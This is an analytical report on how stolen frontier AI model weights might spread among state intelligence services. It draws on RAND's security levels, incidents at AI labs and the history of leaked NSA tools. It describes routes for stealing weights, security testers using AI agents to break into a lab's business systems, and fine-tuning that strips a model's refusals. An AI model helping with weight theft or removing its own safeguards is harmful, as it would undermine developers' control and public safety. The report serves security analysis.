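# Stolen frontier AI weights: how they could spread among state intelligence services, and how states would use them

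## What a thief of model weights gets, and the claim to be tested

Model weights, or parameters, are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and predicts the text that should come next. The weights decide how much each part of the input counts at each step. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how openly companies should release their models, treats the weights as what defines a model's behaviour. Of two models that differ only in their weights, one can write working software while the other produces gibberish.

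Weights start as random numbers. During training, the developer's computers show the model a stretch of text, measure how far its guess at what comes next is from the real continuation, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the guess. They repeat this for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The developer then trains the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

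All of that spending produces a file whose size is the number of parameters times the number of bytes used to store each one. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes. It would fit on an off-the-shelf hard drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in about four and a half hours. Rounding each parameter down to a single byte, which saves memory but somewhat reduces quality, would halve both the file size and the transfer time.

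So finding the weights is expensive, but copying them takes only a disk and a little electricity, and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

Someone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model (inference) without the developer's help or permission. They can also train it further (fine-tuning), which costs far less than the original training. Fine-tuning can add skills, such as a new language or a specialist's vocabulary, and remove the refusals that the developer put in. Bengio and colleagues expect a stolen model to carry much the same risks as one whose weights the developer has published, but possibly with none of the mitigations, because a thief has no reputation, customers or regulator to worry about.

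But the file doesn't contain the training data, the training code or the know-how for building a successor. A thief gets a finished model as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer goes on to build the next one.

No one can take the file back, either. The owner still has the original weights after a thief copies them, and so may not notice the theft. If a copy gets out in public, hosting sites can delete it, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that determined ones will still find a copy that somebody stored or re-posted. By contrast, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a developer can patch or withdraw a closed model, one it keeps on its own machines, if the model turns out to be hazardous. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), users who have downloaded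 weights can copy, modify, host and pass on the model out of the developer's sight. That paper concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, but someone with stolen weights can do the same things.

### Theft, leak, account, distillation

People say that a model has been "stolen" when they mean any of four things, and the differences matter a lot here.

| Route | What the holder gets | Who else gets it | Can the developer withdraw it? |
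|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The exact model, in private | Nobody, unless the thief shares it or is robbed in turn | No |
| Public leak of the weights | The exact model | Anyone who downloads it | No; takedowns only make copies harder to find |
| Access through an account | The model's answers, from the developer's computers | Nobody | Yes, by closing the account |
| Distillation | A different model with part of the original's ability | Depends on whether its maker publishes it | Only the supply of further answers; the new model stays |

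QOSHE's *America's Endangered AI* (2026), a repost of a Foreign Affairs essay, lists several ways to steal model weights: badly configured cloud storage, insiders, compromised suppliers, side channels (physical traces such as a chip's power use) and patient probing of the model through ordinary queries. It describes the last method as difficult but within the reach of China's cyber forces.

Probing for the weights is easy to confuse with distillation, since both involve querying the model through its ordinary interface. A prober tries to recover the weights themselves. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them, so the result has its own weights and only some of the original's ability. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *The AI Security Landscape*,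 his testimony to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, Meserole (2026) warned that distillation carries over a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. The forum's members lose by distillation, but the technical point is sound, because there is no particular reason why a copy trained on helpful answers would inherit the monitoring and filters around the original.

Account access is the weakest of the four. The user sends text and gets text back, and the developer can monitor the exchange, refuse requests or cut the connection. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model this way, but the altered version stays on the company's machines. Even a serious security breach may give an intruder only this kind of access. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used access meant for a contractor to reach Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic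 was releasing only to selected organisations. That access let the group use the model but not copy its weights.

At the other extreme, if the weights leaked publicly, any intelligence service could download them within hours, without running an operation against the company.

### The claim as a chain

The claim under test is that if a powerful model's weights were stolen or leaked, every well-resourced state intelligence service would get a copy, and those states would then turn it into products or weapons. A strong version of this claim was already circulating in 2024, in the debate over security at American AI companies. In that version, an adversary could match trillions of dollars of investment and decades of work by stealing one file, as if Nazi Germany had obtained an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb built at Los Alamos. China was the main worry, with Russia, Iran and North Korea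 close behind. Even in this version, stealing GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, would do little for China without the recipe for building it, and the real danger would come with later models that could automate AI research.

The bomb comparison is right about copying but misleading about use. A copied model needs a data centre before it can do anything, whereas a duplicate bomb arrives ready to detonate. The model can also be used indefinitely, rather than once.

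Taken apart, the claim has four links:

1. A top-tier service, meaning a state intelligence or cyber service able to mount the most capable operations, can steal the weights of a frontier model, one that matches or beats the best of its time.
2. One theft becomes many copies, until every well-resourced service has one.
3. The services that hold a copy can run it.
4. They have reasons to put it to commercial use, or to military and intelligence use.

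Each of these can fail while the others hold, and different evidence would count against each.

**Stealing it.** The best evidence against the first link would be a laboratory whose defences hold against testers with a state's skill, money and patience. Nobody has shown that yet. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 5 December 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The third level may stop criminals, but Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, judges that it falls well short of what would keep out a highly capable state. According to the same article, Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its measures were not enough against sophisticated insiders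 or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Because that admission goes against the company's interest, it is stronger evidence than most outside assessments.

**Spreading.** Most of the dispute is about the second link, where the word "every" makes the claim much stronger. The weights could reach many services in two main ways. In parallel theft, several services independently steal from the same company. In second-hand theft, which intelligence writers call fourth-party collection, one service takes what another has already stolen. A thief might also share the weights with allies, or lose control of the file and accidentally leak it.

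Showing that a few services could steal a model's weights doesn't show that all of them would. Suppose, for illustration, that eight services each have an independent 70 percent chance of stealing a given model. At least one is all but certain to succeed, and on average between five and six do, but the chance that all eight succeed is only about 6 percent. Real attempts wouldn't be independent. An unpatched flaw that lets China in may let Russia in the same week, so the weights would tend to reach either nearly all the services or nearly none. Second-hand theft would further raise the number of services with a copy, because each new holder is another place to steal from.

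*DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, an essay on how much the Chinese company DeepSeek's progress should change forecasts, similarly predicts that China will steal American models and algorithmic secrets if powerful AI comes soon. It also predicts that the United States would do the same to a Chinese company that took the lead and kept its models closed. This symmetry is plausible, but it is a forecast and covers only two states.

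The rival view is that leading services would keep a stolen model to themselves. Like the victim, their governments don't want a terrorist group to have it, and they don't want to give a rival state something they worked hard to get. So a top service might use the weights, guard them against its own adversaries and perhaps give a close ally access. If so, the number of copies depends heavily on how many services can break in at the start. A company that can't keep out the most capable attackers would still reduce that number by keeping out less capable ones.

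This is a decent argument against second-hand spread, and it can be tested against the American hacking tools that several states came to hold. It doesn't rule out parallel theft. If China and Russia can both rob the same laboratory, secrecy by one doesn't keep the weights from the other. A service may also try to keep the weights secret and fail. It can probably protect them if it locks them in a vault, but if it runs the model for thousands of analysts and contractors, it has to put copies on many machines and faces the security problem that the original developer failed to solve.

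A record of valuable stolen technology staying with one thief for years, even though other capable services were looking for it, would count against the claim that stolen weights would spread.

**Running it.** The third link would break if a service held the weights but couldn't find the chips or engineers to use them, or if it took so long to set the model up that better ones had appeared by then. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. That is less reassuring here than it is for most purposes, because the claim is about well-resourced actors. The hardware needed may still separate the richest states from other capable ones.

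States have wanted other people's technology before. The Foreign Affairs essay that QOSHE reposted gives the case of American Superconductor, whose wind-turbine control software the Chinese firm Sinovel stole in 2011. The American company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value, and Sinovel later sold turbines containing the stolen software back to the United States. The essay also cites a catalogue by Harvard and Berkeley researchers of more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. It stresses that the United States failed to protect its assets in every one, which tells us little because a catalogue of thefts will naturally consist of such failures. The catalogue is evidence of a lasting interest in acquiring technology this way, but it doesn't show how often the stolen material proved useful.

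The more serious doubt about the fourth link is that a state may not need the stolen model. The model's value to the state depends on how much better it is than what the state can already get legally, and the free alternatives are good. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recounts OpenAI's finding that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on the practical know-how of biological work. On these figures, a thief of weights gains a head start of about a year or less, and it starts shrinking at once. If states turned out to do nearly everything they wanted with open-weight models and ordinary accounts, that would count heavily against the fourth link.

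A head start can still be very useful to an intelligence service. Mehta writes that US officials had just revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. A service that got such an ability some months before everyone else, and before its targets changed their encryption, could read many of their messages in the meantime.

Commercial use is also harder to keep secret than military or intelligence use. An agency can run a stolen model internally for hacking or surveillance without outsiders ever knowing. A company that sells products built on a stolen model exposes the model's behavior to every customer, including the developer it was stolen from. So a state could have excellent reasons to use a stolen model and still keep it from its own industry. Cases where stolen goods sat unused, or never left the intelligence service, would count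 against the commercial half of the claim but would not refute the half about military and intelligence use.

### The public record so far

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights, but they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

Their statement stops there, and the evidence for 2026 comes from scattered press reports, which describe events other than the theft of weights. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes a security test in which researchers from the firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code, which is worth stealing but isn't weights. The best-known prosecution in the field also concerns other material. US prosecutors indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in 2024 over more than 2,000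 pages of AI trade secrets, including details of Google's chips and infrastructure. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, November 2026) describes companies recruiting for their defence. These few reports can't prove that no theft of weights came to light in 2026.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research. The item rated most important was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security, which it discloses at length. The ranking reflects concern and doesn't measure how often such theft or sabotage has happened.

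The lack of a known example should count very little against the first link. A company with lax security might never learn of a theft, and if it did, the public might not hear about it, as Brundage points out in *Why Security Comes First*. The thief also has good reason to keep quiet. So the public record would probably look much the same whether one careful service had stolen a frontier model or none had.

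The silence is stronger evidence against the strong version of the claim. If half a dozen states had the same American model and were building products on it, many more people would know, and the story could come out in many more ways, such as through a defector, an indictment, or a customer who noticed that a foreign chatbot's answers were oddly similar to Claude's. That similarity alone would not show that the weights had been stolen, because distillation can also produce it.

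## RAND's study of who could steal a frontier model

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five colleagues published in 2024, is the fullest public study of whether a state could steal a frontier model's weights. It sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them and describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the matching class. Much of the later argument about security at AI companies uses these levels, including the assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic that Mehta relayed.

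The researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The others came from the security industry, independent AI work and the study of insider threats. The researchers also went through public records of break-ins. They listed a method of reaching the weights if they found a case of its use, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. For some newer attacks on AI systems, they accepted a majority view that the method was likely to emerge.

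The experts then rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, saw the draft ratings, argued about them in workshops and sent corrections. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods. The final ratings therefore roughly represent the middle of the experts' opinions, and the ratings for states rest partly on testimony that outside readers cannot check.

### Thirty-eight ways in

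The study lists 38 methods of stealing weights, in nine groups. Four of the groups are ordinary hacking: running code on the company's machines without permission, misusing employees' credentials, breaking the system that checks credentials, and bypassing it, for instance through a less secure copy of the data. A fifth group is specific to AI and includes distillation and attempts to recover the weights from a model's answers. The remaining four are eavesdropping and access to isolated networks; physical entry; compromised suppliers; and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

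RAND rated 38 attack methods from 1 to 5 for each type of attacker, where 5 means that a single operation has a better than 80 percent chance of making the method work. The most capable state operations get a 5 on 20 of the methods, standard state operations on nine, and criminals and insiders on only two. The 20 include all five human-intelligence methods, so a company with excellent software security could still lose its weights through an employee.

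States also have methods that hardly anyone else can use, such as placing an agent on the staff or breaking in with weapons. A count of the study's ratings gives nine such methods, though its text says eight. A company that plans only for criminals may not think to guard against them.

These ratings give the chance that an attacker completes one useful step towards the weights at an average technology company with SL1 protection, not the chance of stealing a frontier model. If an operation needs three such steps, each with an independent 80 percent chance, all three succeed only about half the time. The odds are lower still against a company that defends itself better than average.

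However, a service that fails can try another route. RAND points out that states reuse their tools and infrastructure, so one more attack costs them far less than building the capability did. This supports the case for parallel theft, since a service that already breaks into technology companies wouldn't need to start from nothing to target an AI developer.

RAND's researchers thought their ratings might well be too low. Many of the national security experts told them that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. These experts may overrate state hackers after spending their careers on them, but they are best placed to judge.

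### Which services are well-resourced enough

The five classes differ in people, time, money and backing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect research ideas, uses the same definitions.

| Class of operation | People | Time | Budget, up to | Backing | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | SL1 |
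| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable hacker | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard state operations | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4 |
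| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State resources, with infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 |

State resources include the ability to intercept communications networks and legal cover, meaning that the attackers have their own government's permission and needn't fear the police at home. A criminal gang with the same budget would have neither.

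The classes describe operations rather than countries. The same agency might spend $2 million on one target and $500 million on another. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but mount only a handful at OC5. To steal weights with an OC5 operation, a state must therefore be capable of one and want the weights enough to use one of its few top-priority efforts on them.

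RAND gives some figures for the size of national cyber forces. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. The FBI's director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea allegedly spent $400 million to $800 million on its cyber forces, according to a 2015 press report. These figures measure different things, and a count of hackers doesn't measure skill, but they give a sense of scale. A single OC5 operation at full budget would take all of North Korea's alleged cyber spending for one to three years, whereas the United States could pay for several from one year's budget.

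In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, sorted 15 countries into three tiers of cyber power. Only the United States was in the top tier. Australia, Canada, China, France, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom were in the second, and the third included Iran, North Korea, India and Japan. The institute judged cyber power as a whole, including defence and the digital economy, which lowers the rank of a country like North Korea that has capable hackers but little else.

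The United States and China can almost certainly mount OC5 operations, and Russia very probably can. Britain, Israel and France plausibly could if they made stealing a model's weights a national priority. Iran and North Korea fit better at OC4, where RAND also puts many other intelligence agencies. This is a judgement from thin public evidence, and the line between OC4 and OC5 could easily be off by a country or two.

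Under RAND's categories, "every well-resourced state intelligence service" could mean two different groups. If the phrase covers only services capable of OC5, there are perhaps half a dozen, several of them American or allied. If it includes every service at OC4, there are many more, and the claim is harder to satisfy. The number of services that could steal a model also depends on the company's security. A company at SL3 is exposed to the larger group, and reaching SL4 reduces that to the few states willing to mount a top-priority operation against it.

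Some intelligence services could steal the weights much more easily than this suggests, because RAND assumed a foreign attacker working in secret. RAND warned that a company will have far more trouble protecting its weights in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

### What it would take to keep them out

SL1 and SL2 mostly require ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates, multi-factor login and guarded data centres. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few central places and lets authorised staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. It must also assume an attacker may already be inside.

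SL4 moves the critical protections from software into hardware, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At SL5 the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, everyone who goes near them is supervised, and protection matches what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

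RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. In 2024 its researchers judged that nobody could reach SL5 yet, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed on the details of SL3 and on the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to believing that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others said that cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

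That range is wide enough to leave open whether the first link of the claim holds. If the optimists are right, a company could prevent theft with measures that are within reach today, but if the pessimists are right, each of the half-dozen most capable services can get the weights of any model it wants badly enough. The record of well-defended targets is poor, which favours the pessimists. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and the Iranian nuclear programme among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. But the list includes only breaches, so it doesn't show how often strong security works.

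Experts agreed more about confidential computing, which many of them saw as the next big step. The chip keeps data encrypted except while processing it, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the weights. The technology wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

### Why a model on sale is harder to guard

A company could lock a model in a vault and let a few researchers use it there. But to sell access, it has to run the model around the clock on many machines connected, at least indirectly, to the internet. RAND judged that standard products and practices couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL5 design exempts models in production because protecting them to the same standard needs more research.

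Limiting outgoing data is harder for a company running a popular chatbot than for an isolated laboratory. The laboratory might need to send out only short reports and code. If it capped outgoing traffic at 10 kilobytes per second, copying out the weights of the previous section's hypothetical 2-terabyte model would take more than six years. A chatbot that produced a million tokens (word fragments) a second, at four bytes each, would send out 2 terabytes of answers in under six days. Any cap loose enough for that chatbot to work would also let a thief copy out the weights within a week, unless another security measure prevented it.

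RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and seriously harm legitimate work. Based on the arithmetic, each side could be right about different models.

The most detailed attempt at an SL5 design so far mostly avoids the problem. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. Their main case is a company close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to get more and more of a model's value from internal use, so it could keep its best model off the internet without losing the model's main benefit.

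In the draft, all work on protected models happens on an isolated network. This network contains even more restricted "weight enclaves", each confined to one building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues concede that these restrictions may make it infeasible to train a model across several distant sites, which would be a serious drawback for a company whose chips are spread around the country.

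The drafters acknowledge that current chips fall short of the draft's requirements. Some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor, and makers of commercial chips generally don't design against physical attack. The drafters also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

In their agenda, Gekker and colleagues also call for government help, arguing that states pose threats that no single company can handle. Their proposals include a tamper-resistant hardware module to hold the weights and public money for protections that a company can't justify commercially.

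### Where the developers stand

In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced ones starting on SL4. She stressed that no company says so publicly. Her estimate is close to the assessments Mehta relayed, and a company at that stage would be vulnerable to both OC4 and OC5 operations.

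Anthropic has published more than most about which attackers it plans for. In May 2025 it brought into force its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic judged the security half of the standard by whether it gave strong protection against "non-state attackers". A minor revision that month narrowed the standard's scope. Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended this to all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised.

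In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the industry should do. Anthropic (2026) explained that one company might be unable to achieve some of the stronger protections, and cited RAND's verdict on SL5 as an example. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that SL4 is now one of the recommendations for the industry and that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put required protections in place. The company did not lower any existing protections.

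The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July does cover top-tier states. It recommends that, once a model can automate the work of large research teams, its developer make a strong argument that even users backed by such states couldn't do catastrophic harm by stealing it. It suggests this would probably take security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

That is an odd match, because SL4 is meant to stop a state's standard operations. A state would mount a top-priority operation to steal a model that could automate weapons research or AI research, and stopping that calls for SL5. Anthropic qualifies the requirement by tying it to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, but it is hard to see how that would currently exclude China or Russia. The company also says it can't commit to following the recommendations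 unilaterally.

Anthropic's own plans are less specific about the level of security they would reach. In May, it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within the next one or two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, but without matching physical protection, mainly to measure how much the security would reduce productivity. It had also begun using some of the controls in production and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

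Anthropic finds it plausible that its systems could automate top-level research as soon as early 2027, but its target for broadly hardening its internal systems is July 2027. The SL5 Task Force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could then switch it on within six months of deciding to. If AI progress keeps to the fast end of these forecasts, then for a year or more the most valuable models in the world will have protection that their own developers consider too weak.

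Other developers have made less detailed promises. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO for contributing to the SL5 draft, but note that an acknowledgement isn't an endorsement. It also doesn't commit either company to building what the draft describes.

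### Two incidents in October 2026

In October 2026, eSecurity Planet reported that Cathedral, a security start-up, had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Cathedral said the agents needed less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

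The intrusion is poor evidence that an outsider could have taken Claude's weights. Business software and model weights should be on separate systems, and here the separation apparently held. The intrusion does support RAND's high ratings for attacks through suppliers. Salary records would also help a service looking for an employee to bribe. The intrusion also suggests that the staffing figures in the 2024 classes are becoming outdated. If a start-up's agents can do in half a day what once took a skilled team much longer, smaller services may be able to attempt operations that used to need 100 people.

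The alleged intruder at OpenAI was an employee. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that on 30 September staff found an audio recorder behind a television in the company's executive conference room. On 9 October, federal agents arrested an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025 and, according to the complaint, had no authority to attend meetings in that room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), officials described the device as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to model weights.

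Even if the charge is true, the engineer's nationality doesn't show that a government was behind it. A microphone couldn't have copied the weights, but it could have picked up know-how that the weights leave out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider such ideas harder to protect than weights, because they exist in documents, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can convey one. The ideas are also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A service that stole only the weights would have a model that fell behind at that pace, while one that also learned the methods could try to build the next model itself.

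## American hacking tools that several states came to hold

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has built a large collection of tools for breaking into foreign computer networks to gather intelligence. Like model weights, these tools were secret files, expensive to make and almost free to copy. By the summer of 2017, China, Russia and North Korea had all used some of them. Of the digital cases, this one comes closest to testing whether one theft leads to many copies.

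Each tool depends on a vulnerability, a mistake in software such as Windows. An exploit is a program that uses the mistake, for instance to run an attacker's code on somebody else's computer. A vulnerability the software's maker doesn't yet know about is called a zero-day, and no fix for it exists. Once in, the attacker often installs a backdoor, a small program for getting back in later. When the maker learns of the vulnerability, it can issue a patch, and the exploit stops working on computers that have the patch.

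Security researchers call the hackers behind these tools the Equation Group and generally believe them to be the NSA's Tailored Access Operations unit.

### Public release

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered a collection of Equation Group tools to the highest bidder, with some samples as proof. It kept releasing files for eight months. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study for the security company Check Point, gives a timeline for 2017. On 8 January the Shadow Brokers published a list of files showing that they had some of the most powerful tools. Microsoft postponed its February patches, and on 14 March it fixed a first batch of the flaws the tools exploited. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published the tools themselves, including an exploit called EternalBlue.

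EternalBlue attacks the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It requires no password or action by the user, so malicious software can use it to spread automatically between computers. WannaCry, a program that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them, spread this way in May 2017 and hit hundreds of thousands of computers. NotPetya, which followed in June, looked like the same kind of extortion but permanently destroyed data, first in Ukraine and then at companies around the world.

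The US government attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russian military intelligence. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each in the billions of dollars, but Itkin and Cohen put WannaCry's in the hundreds of millions.

Within three months of the American tools' publication, two governments had built them into their own attacks. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry struck, but many computer owners hadn't installed it.

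Public release would spread stolen weights among states at least as well as it spread the American hacking tools. One upload would be enough, as with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023, and no update from the developer could disable the copies. The developer could use its original model to find and fix the software flaws that the copies might find, but could do little else. However, fewer services could run a frontier model than could use EternalBlue, which runs on a cheap laptop.

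A public leak requires someone who wants to publish, though. *Leaked NSA Hacking Tools* (2019), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, notes that most people believe the Shadow Brokers were a front for the Russian government. If they were, a state that held a rival's best tools released them to the world instead of hoarding them.

A state would have less reason to publish stolen weights than stolen hacking tools. When the NSA's tools were published, vendors patched the flaws they relied on, and the NSA lost the use of them. Publishing a model's weights would hurt the developer's business, but the United States would still have a model that worked as well as before. A state far behind in AI might still consider publication worthwhile, because it would catch up with everyone at once.

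### Capture from a tool in use

A Chinese group was using some of the same tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. According to Symantec's 2019 report *Buckeye*, the group Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 with a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA backdoor. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Over the next year and a half it attacked targets in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam, most likely to steal information. Other researchers have linked the group, also known as APT3, to China's Ministry of State Security.

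Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar appeared to be newer than the one the Shadow Brokers later released, with support for more recent versions of Windows. But the group never used FuzzBunch, the control program for the NSA's tools, which suggests that it had only a few of those tools.

Symantec couldn't establish how Buckeye got the NSA's tools. It thought the evidence best fit the explanation that Buckeye had recorded an NSA attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tools from the recording. The other explanations it considered were a poorly secured NSA server and a disloyal insider.

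In *UPSynergy*, another Check Point study, Lechtik and Grossman (2019) found good evidence for this. Buckeye's exploit contained fixed values for numbers that normally change with every connection, scraps of network messages that the program never used, and what looked like the names of a computer and its user. Buckeye had also found its own zero-day to make the exploit work on newer versions of Windows. It would hardly have needed this if it had the NSA's own exploits, since one of them already worked on newer versions.

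The rebuilt exploit was better in some respects. It had to write to chosen places in the victim's memory only three times, while the original had to do so 24 times, though it carried a slight risk of crashing the machine. Lechtik and Grossman think the rebuild took a fraction of the resources the original did. The rebuild still required programmers who understood the inner workings of Windows about as well as the NSA's did, so few services could copy a tool this way.

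Another Chinese group, APT31, got hold of the actual files. Itkin and Cohen compared Jian, an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to APT31, with EpMe, an Equation Group exploit from 2013 or earlier. Both use the same Windows flaw to turn limited access to a computer into full control of it. They also share arbitrary details that two teams would be unlikely to choose independently, including a pair of East Asian characters that mean nothing together in any language. APT31's programmers evidently only partly understood the code they copied. Jian contains code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw, and a debugging message that misdescribes how the flaw works.

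They had done this by October 2014. Itkin and Cohen couldn't tell whether APT31 picked up the files during an NSA attack on a Chinese target, during an attack on someone else whose network APT31 was also watching, or by breaking into the NSA's own attack servers. Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, later caught Jian in use, possibly against an American target, and reported it to Microsoft, which issued the patch in March 2017.

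Most of this doesn't apply to weights. An operator who attacks a computer has to send the exploit there, and anyone recording the traffic can keep a copy. An intelligence service that uses a stolen model sends questions to its own data centre and gets text back, but the weights stay there. A victim may capture malware that the model wrote, but can't recover the model from it. The closest equivalent is distillation, which yields only a partial copy.

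Equipment in the field is an exception, because a state that put a model on drones or vehicles near a front line would risk losing a machine with the weights in its memory. A 2-terabyte model is far too big for a drone, so the risk applies mainly to much smaller models.

The best-documented cases of NSA tools secretly reaching another state are those of Buckeye and APT31. Buckeye probably got its tools through capture, and APT31 plausibly did too. The history of hacking tools therefore makes secret spread look easier than it would be for weights.

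### Parallel theft

In early March 2021 Microsoft patched a set of flaws in Exchange, software many organisations use to run their own email. The flaws let an attacker without a password take over any Exchange server reachable from the internet. *Number of APT groups exploiting the latest Exchange vulnerabilities grows*, by the security company ESET, reports that more than ten hacking groups used them, nearly all devoted to espionage, and that more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries were affected. In some cases several groups targeted the same organisation.

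Many of the groups began attacking within a day of the patches, and one targeted about 650 servers. But ESET thinks at least four probably had the exploit before the patches, which would mean they didn't work it out by studying Microsoft's fixes.

The ten groups in ESET's count did not come from ten different states. The intelligence company Recorded Future identifies three of the early groups as Chinese, like Hafnium, the group that Microsoft first blamed. Packet Storm's *Vexing Mystery Surrounds 0 Day Attacks On Exchange Servers* reports Chinese ties for two of the groups that joined the attacks after the patches. It also describes three clusters of attackers that the security firm FireEye had seen since January, but these may not be additional groups, because security companies use different names for the same hackers. The known spread of the exploit was therefore largely within China.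 This is good evidence that a capability can spread quickly among one state's groups, but poor evidence that it spreads between states.

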